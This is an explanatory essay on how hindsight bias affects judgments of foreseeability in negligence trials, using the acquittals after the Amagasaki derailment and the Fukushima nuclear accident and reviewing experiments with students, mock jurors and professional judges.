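# Hindsight bias and the judgment of past risks in prosecutions after technological disasters

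## What a court must decide after a disaster, and how hindsight interferes

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more likely, or more foreseeable, than people without that knowledge do. The psychologist Fischhoff described the effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* in 1975 and found that people were largely unaware of it in themselves. The bias creates a particular difficulty in trials for criminal negligence. Negligence is a failure to take care, and a court must judge it by what the accused knew or could have known before the harm. But the trial takes place only because the harm occurred, so everyone in the courtroom knows an outcome that the accused did not know at the time of the decision.

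Lawyers and economists call the required standpoint ex ante, which means judging a decision only by what the decision-maker knew or could have known when making it. Some courts try to ensure this by withholding the outcome from the people who decide the case. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) describes an American case, *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who seemed to be reaching for a weapon. The appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. A court trying a fatal accident cannot withhold the outcome, because the prosecution has to prove the deaths as part of the offence.

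### Two disasters and their trials

On the morning of 25 April 2005, a rapid train on the Fukuchiyama Line of West Japan Railway (JR West) entered a curve at Amagasaki, near Osaka, at about 115 km/h, where the limit was 70. The train derailed and hit an apartment building, killing 106 passengers and the driver. The indictment counted 493 injured, while The Japan Times (2017) reported 562. Prosecutors charged only Masao Yamazaki, a former safety director who had become president of the company. The Kobe District Court found him not guilty in January 2012 (Claims Journal, 2012, *Japan Railway Chief Not Guilty in 2005 Derailment*). Prosecutors twice declined to charge three other former presidents, but the three stood trial because a citizens' panel voted for indictment in October 2009 and again in March 2010 (Maeda, 2017, *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*). The Kobe court acquitted them in September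 2013, and the Supreme Court of Japan (2017) made the acquittals final on 12 June 2017.

The Fukushima case began with the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011, which sent a tsunami over the site of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Three reactors lost power and cooling, and hydrogen explosions wrecked two reactor buildings over the next three days. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people, but the criminal charge covered only 44 people who died because the explosions forced an evacuation or cut off their hospital care, and 13 whom the explosions injured. The defendants were three former executives of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO): the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the vice presidents Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. Here too, prosecutors had declined to charge the defendants and citizens' panels had overruled that decision.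 The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) dismissed the last appeal on 5 March 2025, ending what AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025) calls the only criminal trial to arise from the accident.

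When Japanese prosecutors decide against a charge, a panel of 11 randomly chosen citizens can order an indictment by voting for it twice, with at least eight votes each time. A court then appoints private lawyers, called designated lawyers, to act as prosecutors. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020) counts 13 people tried this way after the panels gained the power in 2009, of whom courts convicted two. Because convictions in such cases are rare and professional prosecutors had already thought the evidence insufficient, the acquittals of the three railway presidents and the TEPCO executives are, on their own, weak evidence that judges were correcting for hindsight. However, prosecutors themselves chose to charge Yamazaki, and that case also failed.

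### Criminal negligence in Japan

All these defendants were charged with professional negligence resulting in death or injury, under Article 211 of the Penal Code. The article covers anyone who "fails to exercise due care required in the pursuit of social activities" and thereby kills or injures another person, according to the English text on Japanese Law Translation, a government database. Lawyers usually translate the Japanese term for "social activities" as "professional" or "business". In the 2017 wording, the maximum penalty is five years' imprisonment or a fine of one million yen. Causing a death by ordinary negligence, outside such activities, carries only a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Neither offence requires intent to harm.

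The accused must be an individual, so a court cannot convict a company based on the combined knowledge of its departments. The Japan Times (2013) attributed the acquittal of the railway presidents to a strict application of the law on the responsibility of specific individuals. After the final ruling four years later, victims called for a reform that would let prosecutors charge corporations (The Japan Times, 2017).

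If a café owner keeps an old toaster on the counter for customers and it explodes and injures one of them, a court must decide whether the owner breached a duty of care. *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (Maeda, 2025), a commentary on the last TEPCO ruling, divides this duty into a duty to foresee the result and a duty to avoid it, each of which presupposes that the accused could have done so. The injury was foreseeable if an ordinary person could have predicted it specifically enough to be bound to act. The duty to avoid it is a concrete precaution that the owner was legally bound to take, perhaps having the toaster inspected. That precaution must also have been able to prevent the injury. If no inspection would have found the fault, the owner is not guilty, even if they were casual about safety.

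The prosecution has to prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt, which limits what an acquittal means. In the Fukushima case, the judges held that the evidence did not establish, beyond reasonable doubt, the foreseeability that the offence requires. A court could reach the same conclusion about a risk that it thought was probably foreseeable. The ruling is therefore narrower than The Japan Times (2025) suggested when it reported that the Supreme Court had supported the lower courts' decisions that the accident was "unpredictable".

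The amount of foreseeability required varies from case to case, and Japanese courts set it in relation to the precaution demanded. Justice Onuki wrote in a separate opinion in the railway case that how much foreseeability negligence requires depends on the facts and on the particular duty the accused is said to have breached. The Tokyo High Court reasoned similarly about the nuclear plant, where the precaution at issue was a shutdown, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision. In the café, a single smell of burning last month might be enough to oblige the owner to unplug the toaster and call an electrician, but it would hardly oblige the owner to close the café until someone had rewired the building.

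Maeda describes the court's task as weighing four things: the value of the activity, the gravity of the harm to be expected, how foreseeable that harm was, and how demanding a precaution the public expects. These can conflict, as they do at a nuclear plant, where the very grave harm is a reason to act on a fainter warning but the very high cost of precautions is a reason to wait for a stronger one. Scholars have long disagreed about how faint a warning can be and still require precautions. From the mid-1960s, amid widespread harm from industrial pollution, some argued that a vague unease about danger could be enough to require strict ones. Maeda thinks the designated lawyers' case against the TEPCO executives rested on this theory, and reads the outcome as confirmation that unease is not necessarily enough.

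Even so, courts have convicted people of the offence who were far from the scene of the harm, including people at the top of an organisation. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction of a health ministry official over blood products contaminated with HIV. The official had left the products on sale and in use when it was foreseeable that deaths were almost inevitable. The court's *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2015) describes the official's duty as taking sufficient administrative measures, including consulting other parts of the ministry. In May 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld the conviction of a bus company's president for a crash that killed 15 people on a ski tour, as Jiji Press reported in *Bus Operators Found Guilty Again over 2016 Crash in Karuizawa* (2026).

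### What knowledge of the accident does to a judgment

Suppose that some neighbours of the café, asked before the explosion, put the chance of such an accident at one in ten thousand. Others, asked after hearing about the explosion, say that anyone could have seen a one-in-a-hundred chance of it. Both groups have the same facts about the toaster, except that the second group knows about the explosion. The difference between their estimates is hindsight bias, and in a trial it directly affects judgments about whether the accident was foreseeable.

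Outcome bias means judging a decision worse because it turned out badly, even when the judged probability of harm is unchanged. Suppose the manufacturer had tested thousands of these toasters, and everyone accepts, both before and after the injury, that the risk was one in ten thousand. People who hear about the injured customer may still call the owner more careless than they would have if nobody had been hurt. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separate this effect from hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome can raise the probability that people assign to it, which then lowers their opinion of the decision, or it can lower their opinion directly. Baron and Hershey told their participants the probabilities in order to isolate the direct effect. Even a court that estimates the risk perfectly is exposed to outcome bias when it decides whether running that risk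 was a breach of duty.

The explosion can also be valid evidence of the earlier risk. Wittlin gives the example of an exploding toaster. Dangerous toasters explode more often than safe ones, so an explosion is evidence that this one was dangerous. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a proposition after new evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true divided by its probability if it is false. Suppose one old toaster in a hundred has a hidden fault that gives it a one-in-50 chance of exploding within a year, while a sound toaster has a one-in-100,000 chance. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 2,000, so after the explosion the odds are 2,000 to 99, or a probability of about 95%.

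But a toaster can be faulty without its owner being negligent. When the dispute is about someone's assessment of a risk, Wittlin argues that the inference from accident to negligence needs two steps. The accident must tend to show that the assessment was wrong, and the error must tend to show that the assessment was unreasonable. If the fault was deep inside the casing, the first condition is met but the second is not. The first step also has limits, because one accident adds very little information about a risk that was already well measured. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. Drawing from an unknown deck teaches something about its proportion of red cards, but drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back teaches nothing, because the proportion is already known.

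Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that a court may also treat an accident as evidence of what a defendant probably thought beforehand, if the defendant was in a position to know the danger and now has a motive not to be frank about it. For example, a café owner who heard the toaster crackle every morning may not want to admit it after an accident. Judges have less need for this inference when they have heard months of testimony and have internal emails and memos in evidence.

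The philosopher Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, arguing that the shift in judgment is often fully rational, even for someone who has every document the decision-maker had. People are seldom certain how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so learning that the conclusion was true gives them reason to think the evidence supported it more strongly than it had seemed to. This applies most naturally where everyone agrees on what the reports said but experts disagree about how much weight they deserved, as was largely the case in the TEPCO trial. Hedden accepts that people can overdo the adjustment. The argument also does not settle the court's question, because the evidence may have been stronger than it looked without an ordinary person having been able to see that.

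The definition at the start of this section describes hindsight bias as a difference between people who know the outcome and people who do not, but it does not specify how much of that difference is error. Legal scholars disagree about this. Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, describes a debate over using outcomes as evidence of fault. Opponents hold that hindsight bias distorts the estimates of judges and juries, and supporters reply that judges and juries are properly updating the probability of fault. Both sides can be right about the same verdict if only part of the shift in estimates is justified.

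Trials after disasters raise the questions of how strongly hindsight distorts judgment and what risks come with correcting for it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, presented the case for and against a flood precaution to one group as it stood before any flood, and to another group after a flood. The majority decision differed between the groups, though the participants were not judges in a criminal court. If a court corrects for hindsight by requiring strong proof of foreseeability, it protects people who could not have known of the danger, but it may also protect people who were warned of a rare catastrophe, understood the warning, and carried on.

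## Experiments with students and mock jurors

Psychologists usually measure hindsight bias by giving two groups the same account of some events. The hindsight group learns how the events ended before judging them, while the foresight group judges without knowing the outcome. If the experimenters assign people to the groups at random and keep everything else the same, knowledge of the outcome is the likely cause of any large difference between their judgments.

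### Fischhoff's historical scenarios

Fischhoff ran the first experiment of this kind with students at two Israeli universities. Each passage they read described a real event in about 150 words. One was about the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two about patients in psychotherapy. Each event had four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A foresight group gave the four outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%. Four hindsight groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four were given a false one.

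In one run of the war scenario, students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who read no outcome and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them the average estimate for an outcome was higher among students who had read that it happened. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Only 2.1% of the students who read an outcome gave it a 100% chance, and nearly 30% rated it no higher than the average among students who read no outcome.

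Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. The war passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.78 on average, and students who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Similarly, after an accident, a single company memo that mentioned the danger could stand out to a court from the hundreds that did not.

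Some of this shift may be reasonable learning from the outcome, as Fischhoff acknowledged, and nobody can calculate the correct probability of a unique war. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above those of the foresight group, not significantly less than the original gap of 10.8. Another 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. This last task resembles what a court does when it asks what an ordinary person in the defendant's position would have predicted.

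Hindsight also affects people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study with Ruth Beyth in which people estimated, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates, and they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Witnesses who testify years after an accident about how dangerous something seemed at the time may make the same mistake in good faith, so emails and minutes from the time are better evidence.

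### A flood and a fixed rule for deciding

Kamin and Rachlinski framed the question as a lawsuit. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to actors for about 30 minutes while watching slides of the speakers. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. Ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood, which would do about $1,000,000 of damage. An operator on duty through the winter could prevent this by raising the bridge, but would cost $100,000 a year.

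The foresight group heard the evidence at a meeting of the city's planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The hindsight group heard it at a civil trial. By then the city had decided not to hire an operator. In the bridge's first winter, a barge and some ice had lodged under it, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner sued. Six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector claimed that boats had broken loose in winter four or five times in 40 years, but could not recall a specific case.

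Both groups had to apply a rule based on a formula of the American judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Here B was $100,000 and L was $1,000,000, so the participants had to require the operator if they thought that the chance of a preventable flood in any year was more than 10%. The judge in the trial version also told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

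In the foresight group, 6 of 25 people (24%) wanted to hire the operator. In the hindsight group, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. A third group of 25 heard the same trial, but the judge told them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. Fourteen of them (56%) held the city liable.

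Like the exploding toaster, the flood in the first winter was some evidence about the earlier risk. Someone who had considered annual chances of 5% and 15% equally likely should afterwards think 15% three times as likely as 5%. But the judge's instruction prohibited this reasoning, so the students in the hindsight group failed to follow it even if their updated estimates were sensible.

The groups were small, so the difference of 34 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. The true effect could be under 10 points or over 50. The test of the warning is just as imprecise, and a 15-point reduction in findings of liability could easily have gone undetected. Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) provides better support for the view that warnings fail. It concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

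Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge other limits. They did not tell the trial groups that the bakery had the burden of proof, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. The probability estimates also clustered on either side of the 10% line. Among those who decided against the city, the average estimate was 17.8% in the two trial groups and 15.9% in the foresight group, a difference that was not significant. Some participants may have decided first whether the flood was likely enough and then picked a number to match. The experiment also does not show how much of the effect would remain under the higher standard of proof in a criminal court.

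### A railroad ordered to stop its trains

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested 277 people eligible for jury service instead of students. A survey firm recruited them to watch a videotaped summary of a case. A federal safety board had declared a section of track hazardous and ordered a railroad company to stop running freight trains on it until the company had improved it. The 102 people in the foresight group decided whether the order should stand. The 175 people in the hindsight group learned that the trains had kept running legally, because the order had not yet taken effect, and that a derailment had then polluted a river. They decided whether the company should pay punitive damages, which an American court can add to ordinary compensation to punish a defendant.

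Punitive damages require more than negligence. Under the jury instructions, the company had to have consciously disregarded a grave danger, in a gross departure from the care an ordinary person would take. In *What Juries Can't Do Well*, Hastie and Viscusi (1998) report that 67% of the hindsight group decided against the company, compared with 33% of the foresight group, even though this standard should have made the hindsight group more reluctant to do so. On average, the hindsight group put the probability of a serious accident at 59% and the foresight group put it at 34%, although the experimenters had told everyone to judge from the standpoint of the time before the accident.

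Half the participants had to decide as jurors and half to give their opinion as citizens. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, obtained separate figures for the two groups from Hastie. Among those acting as jurors, the share against the railroad rose from 37% in foresight to 59% in hindsight. Among those acting as citizens, it rose from 29% to 75%. The relevant increase for a trial is the jurors' 22 points, not the 34 points for all participants together. Lempert suggests that being asked to think as a juror may make people more careful, although chance could explain part of the difference between the groups.

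Almost the same share of the hindsight group decided against the railroad whether they were told that the accident had caused $240,000 of damage or $24 million. The bias seems to have come almost entirely from learning that an accident had happened, rather than how bad it was. Neither version involved any deaths, however, so the result may not apply to a disaster that killed 107 people.

Lempert's main criticism is that the two groups did not receive the same facts. The foresight group read that derailments usually do little damage and that in many trains only about one car in a hundred carried detergent, the dangerous cargo here. They also read, twice, that no train had ever derailed at this bridge. The hindsight materials left out the first two facts and included the third only once. The hindsight group was also told that a court had already found the railroad negligent, which implies that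 the accident was foreseeable. Lempert concludes that these differences alone could have produced higher estimates in the hindsight group, even if its members had no hindsight bias, but expects that real jurors do have it.

In a reply, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, Hastie and Viscusi (2002) maintain that the groups had the same information apart from the accident, and point out that a peer-reviewed journal had published the experiment. They also argue that flaws in the materials would have affected the judges and the mock jurors in their research equally. This last argument defends their comparison of judges with jurors, but it does not show how much of the 22 points came from hindsight and how much from the missing facts. Lempert quotes specific passages from the materials, and the reply does not address them one by one. It is safest to treat the railroad figures as an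 upper estimate. Lempert also notes that the oil company Exxon helped to pay for the research while it was fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but he regards this as a reason to check the work closely, not to dismiss it.

### The average effect and recent replications

Most research on hindsight bias does not involve courts, and the average effect is smaller than these two legal experiments suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. They call this effect small, but add that experiments with "almanac" questions, which ask about facts that people could look up, can produce unusually large effects. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, reports that a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault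 and colleagues found a larger average effect, though still between small and medium.

Many researchers report the effect as d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are equal in size. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the hindsight group would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen member of the foresight group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

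Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) very closely replicated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. They found an average d of 0.60 among 890 participants, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 participants and found an average d of 0.40, according to a separate FORRT entry.

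Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect size d was only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024, but its title and main finding are so close to those of the Brazilian study that the two entries may describe the same data. The larger of the two samples supports Fischhoff, as do decades of other experiments, but the Brazilian result is a reason not to assume that the effect will be large in every population or scenario.

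### From an average to a single verdict

A verdict is a yes-or-no decision, so even a small shift in people's estimates can change it if many of those estimates are close to the threshold. If 24% of people would require a precaution in foresight, as in the flood experiment, and estimates follow a bell curve, a shift with a d of 0.35 would raise this share to about 36%, and the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found would raise it to about 46%. The rise to 58% in the flood experiment corresponds to a d of about 0.9, more than twice the average in the older meta-analysis. In a case so weak that only 2% would require the precaution in foresight, a d of 0.35 would raise the share to just 4% and make almost no difference to the outcome.

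An average also cannot show whether hindsight produced a particular verdict. In Kamin and Rachlinski's hindsight group, about 58 of every 100 people held the city liable. The foresight result suggests that about 24 of them would have wanted the operator anyway, assuming that the flood did not push anyone towards the city's side. The flood changed the minds of the other 34, but an individual verdict does not show whether the person who gave it was one of the 24 or one of the 34. Even a bias this strong does not justify dismissing a finding of negligence just because the people who made it knew about the accident.

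Disasters may produce more hindsight bias than the average experiment. Gordon reviews evidence that the bias is stronger for negative outcomes, and some evidence that it is stronger for outcomes that contradict expectations. A fatal accident at a plant that most people thought safe is both negative and unexpected. But some psychologists argue that an extremely surprising event can have the opposite effect and make people feel they could never have predicted it, though the evidence for this is disputed. People also seem to show less hindsight bias about bad outcomes that reflect on themselves, so an executive and a bereaved family could both be sincere when they disagree about how predictable an accident was.

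### Hazards with a chance of one in 10,000 a year

None of these experiments involved a probability close to one in 10,000. The average foresight estimate for the least likely outcome in Fischhoff's first experiment was 6.3%, the rule in the flood case set a threshold of 10%, and the mock jurors' foresight estimate in the railroad case was about a third. The chance of an extreme tsunami or a similar hazard in any given year may be hundreds of times smaller than these figures.

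How far the results apply to rare hazards depends on how the bias works at low probabilities. Fischhoff also expressed the shifts in judged probability as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and multiplied them by more when the outcome had seemed less likely. If the odds also doubled for a hazard of one in 10,000, people in hindsight would put it at about two in 10,000. If the bias instead added Fischhoff's average of 10.8 percentage points, they would put it at about 11%, more than a thousand times the original figure. The published experiments do not show which estimate is more accurate.

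Hastie and Viscusi cite research showing that people tend to overestimate small risks once somebody has drawn attention to them, and to neglect risks that nobody has identified. An accident draws attention to a risk, so hindsight could greatly raise jurors' estimates of it. Lempert, however, thinks that a well-established rate might limit the bias. If a vaccine had caused a serious reaction once in every 50,000 doses over 20 million doses, for example, jurors would have a firm number to rely on. Lempert suggested that such a case would test whether hindsight misleads jurors about risk better than the railroad case, which had no such rate.

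The vaccine example does not help much with the rarest natural hazards, because there are not thousands of earlier cases to count. The annual chance comes from a model, and experts may disagree about whether to believe it. Hindsight could then leave people's estimate of that chance unchanged and still make them think that the most alarming expert obviously deserved to be believed, much as Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts in the passage were important.

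The verdict also depends on the level of risk at which a precaution becomes a duty. Kamin and Rachlinski told their participants to use a threshold of 10%, whereas a criminal court may have to set its own. Doubling the estimated risk from one to two in 10,000 changes the verdict only if the threshold lies between those figures. A court that requires action only against much more probable dangers could overestimate a rare hazard several times over and still acquit.

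### Juries, citizens' panels and other countries

The participants in both legal experiments decided alone, while real jurors discuss the case first. Lempert argues that discussion might reduce the bias, particularly if a judge has warned the jurors about it and they remind one another of the warning. In their reply, Hastie and Viscusi agree that the lack of deliberation is a reason for caution, but cite studies of groups as evidence that discussion is unlikely to cure a strong bias in individuals. Other scholars conclude from the research that groups are somewhat less susceptible than individuals. Both views could be right, since discussion could reduce the bias slightly without removing it.

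Voting could magnify hindsight bias. Suppose juries of 12 are drawn from people like those in the flood experiment, and each jury adopts the view that at least seven members held at the start. If 24% of individuals would decide against the city, only about 1% of juries would, but if 58% of individuals would, so would about 60% of juries. Real juries do not work so mechanically, and many must be unanimous, but the calculation shows why a modest change in individual opinions can produce a much larger change in group decisions.

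Experiments with laypeople apply more directly to the Japanese citizens' panels that ordered the indictments than to the professional judges who acquitted the defendants. They are still an imperfect guide to the panels, because a panel decides whether the accused should stand trial, not whether they are guilty.

The two legal experiments used Stanford students and American citizens, and neither included a Japanese sample. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in people from many parts of the world, and Fischhoff's English-speaking and Hebrew-speaking students showed similar patterns. The weak result in Brazil could reflect a difference between populations, the choice of scenarios, or chance. A Japanese citizens' panel would probably show some hindsight bias, but the American figures of 22 or 34 percentage points are not a sound estimate of its size.

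## Experiments with professional judges

Courts often assume that judges can disregard something they know, even where they would not trust a jury to do so. The US Supreme Court presumes that a judge sitting without a jury ignores inadmissible evidence. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this assumption in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) by giving American judges hypothetical cases. In one, a man convicted of a drug offence had cooperated with prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. The prosecutors then asked for a longer sentence because he had revealed that he helped make methamphetamine in a way that endangered a 15-year-old girl. Thirteen of 15 judges refused the request, but those 13 still sentenced him to an average of 85.9 months in prison. Twelve judges who had not seen the information all chose the minimum of 78 months.

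The groups were very small, but the result shows how a judge can rule correctly on a piece of information and still be influenced by it. Knowing about the deaths could affect a judge in a disaster trial in the same way.

### Appeals, auditors and a German negligence case

The same three researchers had reported hindsight bias among judges in 2001, in a study of 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the pre-trial work in American federal courts. The judges read how an appeal had supposedly ended, then said which outcome had been most likely. Learning an outcome significantly changed their answers, and they overestimated how predictable that outcome had been.

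Predicting the outcome of an appeal is quite different from deciding whether somebody was negligent. In *Hindsight Bias als fachübergreifendes Problem*, an essay on hindsight bias across professions, the legal scholar Falk repeats the scholar Teichman's criticism that the task was "somewhat synthetic". Judges rarely have to estimate how likely an appeal was to succeed once they know the result. The experiment shows that judges' estimates are susceptible to hindsight bias, but it does not establish whether the bias also affects their rulings.

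Studies of negligence come closer to a real ruling, but their results conflict. Wistrich and colleagues cite two of them. In a 1993 experiment by Anderson, Lowe and Reckers, knowing the outcome significantly biased judges' evaluations of auditors. When Hastie and Viscusi compared judges with mock jurors, the judges leaned towards hindsight bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that judges resist the bias, because the experiment may have tested too few people to detect it.

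Bigus and Georgiou (2025) take judges' hindsight bias about auditors as established and use a mathematical model of auditors' incentives to work out its consequences. In the model, auditors who expect biased judges will probably do more checking than is worthwhile. They did not measure how real auditors behave, but the model shows why the bias would matter even to people who never end up in court.

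The experiment closest to the Japanese trials was published by Oeberst and Goeckenjan in 2016 and dealt with negligence in criminal law. They recruited 84 German judges during training courses and randomly assigned them to read a case with or without its outcome. The judges assessed how foreseeable the harm had been and whether the defendant had been negligent. Those who knew the outcome rated the harm as significantly more foreseeable, and those higher ratings were associated with more frequent findings of negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* gives long extracts from the results.

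Oeberst and Goeckenjan conclude that knowing the outcome made the harm seem more foreseeable to the judges, which in turn led them to find negligence. The random assignment supports the first claim. The second is harder to establish because the same judges rated foreseeability and decided on negligence, and some may have blamed the defendant first and then rated the harm as foreseeable to match. Either way, knowing the outcome affected how the judges rated foreseeability, an element of the offence that courts are supposed to assess from the standpoint of the time before the harm occurred.

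The bias did not appear in every answer. Before describing particular outcomes, the researchers asked how foreseeable it was that some harm would occur, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. In the example of the café with the old toaster, this would mean that hindsight makes an explosion that injures a customer seem more foreseeable, but not trouble with the toaster in general. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the groups understood the general question differently, since judges in the hindsight group could think of the actual harm while the others had to guess. If the difference between specific and general harm is real, it matters in Japan, where the accused must have been able to predict the harm fairly specifically.

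The sample was also small. If the two groups were equal in size, an experiment like this would detect a bias with a d of 0.35, the average in the older meta-analysis, only about a third of the time. The German judges may therefore have been more biased than the average participant in such studies, or the researchers may have been somewhat lucky to find a clear result. The judges were also early in their careers, with an average age of 31 and between one and eight years of trial experience.

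### Company directors after a bankruptcy

A much larger experiment tested people who judge business failures for a living. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, surveyed 727 members of a European association of insolvency professionals. They came from 37 countries and averaged 21 years in their professions. Most were lawyers or insolvency practitioners and only 49 were judges, but 87% of participants investigated or decided directors' liability in their work. The researchers excluded 94 people who had gone through the case too quickly to have read it properly, which left 633.

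The participants read about a listed company in financial trouble, whose new chief executive proposed a risky rescue plan. The story stopped there for the foresight group. The hindsight group read another paragraph, in which the company went bankrupt, its employees lost their jobs, and several of its suppliers failed. The researchers asked this group to ignore the bankruptcy and estimate how likely it had been when the executive presented the plan.

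The hindsight group put the probability at 52.1% on average and the foresight group put it at 48.5%, a small difference (d of about 0.2). The groups differed far more in their opinions of the plan itself. On an 11-point scale, where higher numbers meant a worse plan, the average was 4.83 in foresight and 6.19 in hindsight (d of about 0.66). Participants also rated the executive's legal responsibility on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.39 in foresight and 2.82 in hindsight, even though the foresight group had answered assuming that the company did go bankrupt.

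Most of this looks like outcome bias, since a rise of under four percentage points in the estimated risk can hardly explain why the plan seemed so much worse. Knowing about the bankruptcy made these professionals harsher, but on average they still did not think the executive was legally responsible, as the hindsight group's average rating on that question was well below four, the middle of the scale.

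Strohmaier and colleagues also asked about belief in free will, as a rough measure of the desire to blame and punish. Learning of the bankruptcy lowered opinions of the plan by 1.79 points among people with a relatively strong belief in free will and by 0.95 among those with a weaker belief. Judgments of legal responsibility showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the two groups in estimated probability was too small to rule out chance. The measure of punitiveness is indirect, but the results fit the idea that some professionals judge a decision more harshly because they want someone held responsible for the damage.

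The researchers then ran a second experiment with 1,002 insolvency professionals from around the world, only 24 of whom were judges. They reported hindsight and outcome bias across the two studies. The experiments are good evidence that legal training and long experience do not make people immune to these biases, but they provide little evidence about whether judges differ from lawyers.

### Rulings on police searches

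The best evidence that judges can resist hindsight comes from a different area of law, police searches in the United States. Under the Constitution, the police need "probable cause" to search. If an officer asks for a warrant, a judge decides whether there is probable cause before anyone knows what the search will find. But the police can search a car without a warrant, and a judge may later have to decide whether they had probable cause, knowing what they found. The legal test is the same in both situations, so researchers can compare foresight with hindsight using a task that judges really perform.

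Wistrich and colleagues gave judges a case about a police officer outside a rock concert. The officer had seen a nervous-looking man fiddle with something in the trunk of a BMW before going in. Later, the officer approached the car to close an open window and smelled what seemed, based on a training session several years earlier, to be burnt methamphetamine. The car contained eye drops, a local map and some empty beer cans.

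In the foresight version, the officer asked for a warrant to search the trunk, and 11 of 46 judges (23.9%) would have granted it. In the hindsight version, the officer searched without one and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that evening. Thirteen of the 47 judges who read this version (27.7%) found probable cause and would have admitted the evidence. The other 34 would have excluded it, despite knowing that the officer's suspicion had been correct and that the evidence pointed to a murder.

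These numbers alone do not rule out a substantial bias. The difference of four percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be as large as the 22 points found among mock jurors in the railroad case. The researchers calculated that the experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a 30-point difference but only a 21% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) largely removed this doubt with three further experiments on 900 state and federal judges. The judges again made similar rulings in foresight and hindsight, but hindsight seemed to affect their estimates of what a search was likely to find. They therefore had the bias, but it did not change their rulings.

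This complicates the 2001 result about appeals, which also concerned estimates. Hindsight may change a judge's estimate of the odds without changing the ruling. In the German experiment, however, judgments of foreseeability and findings of negligence shifted together. Explaining this difference would help predict how judges behave in a disaster trial.

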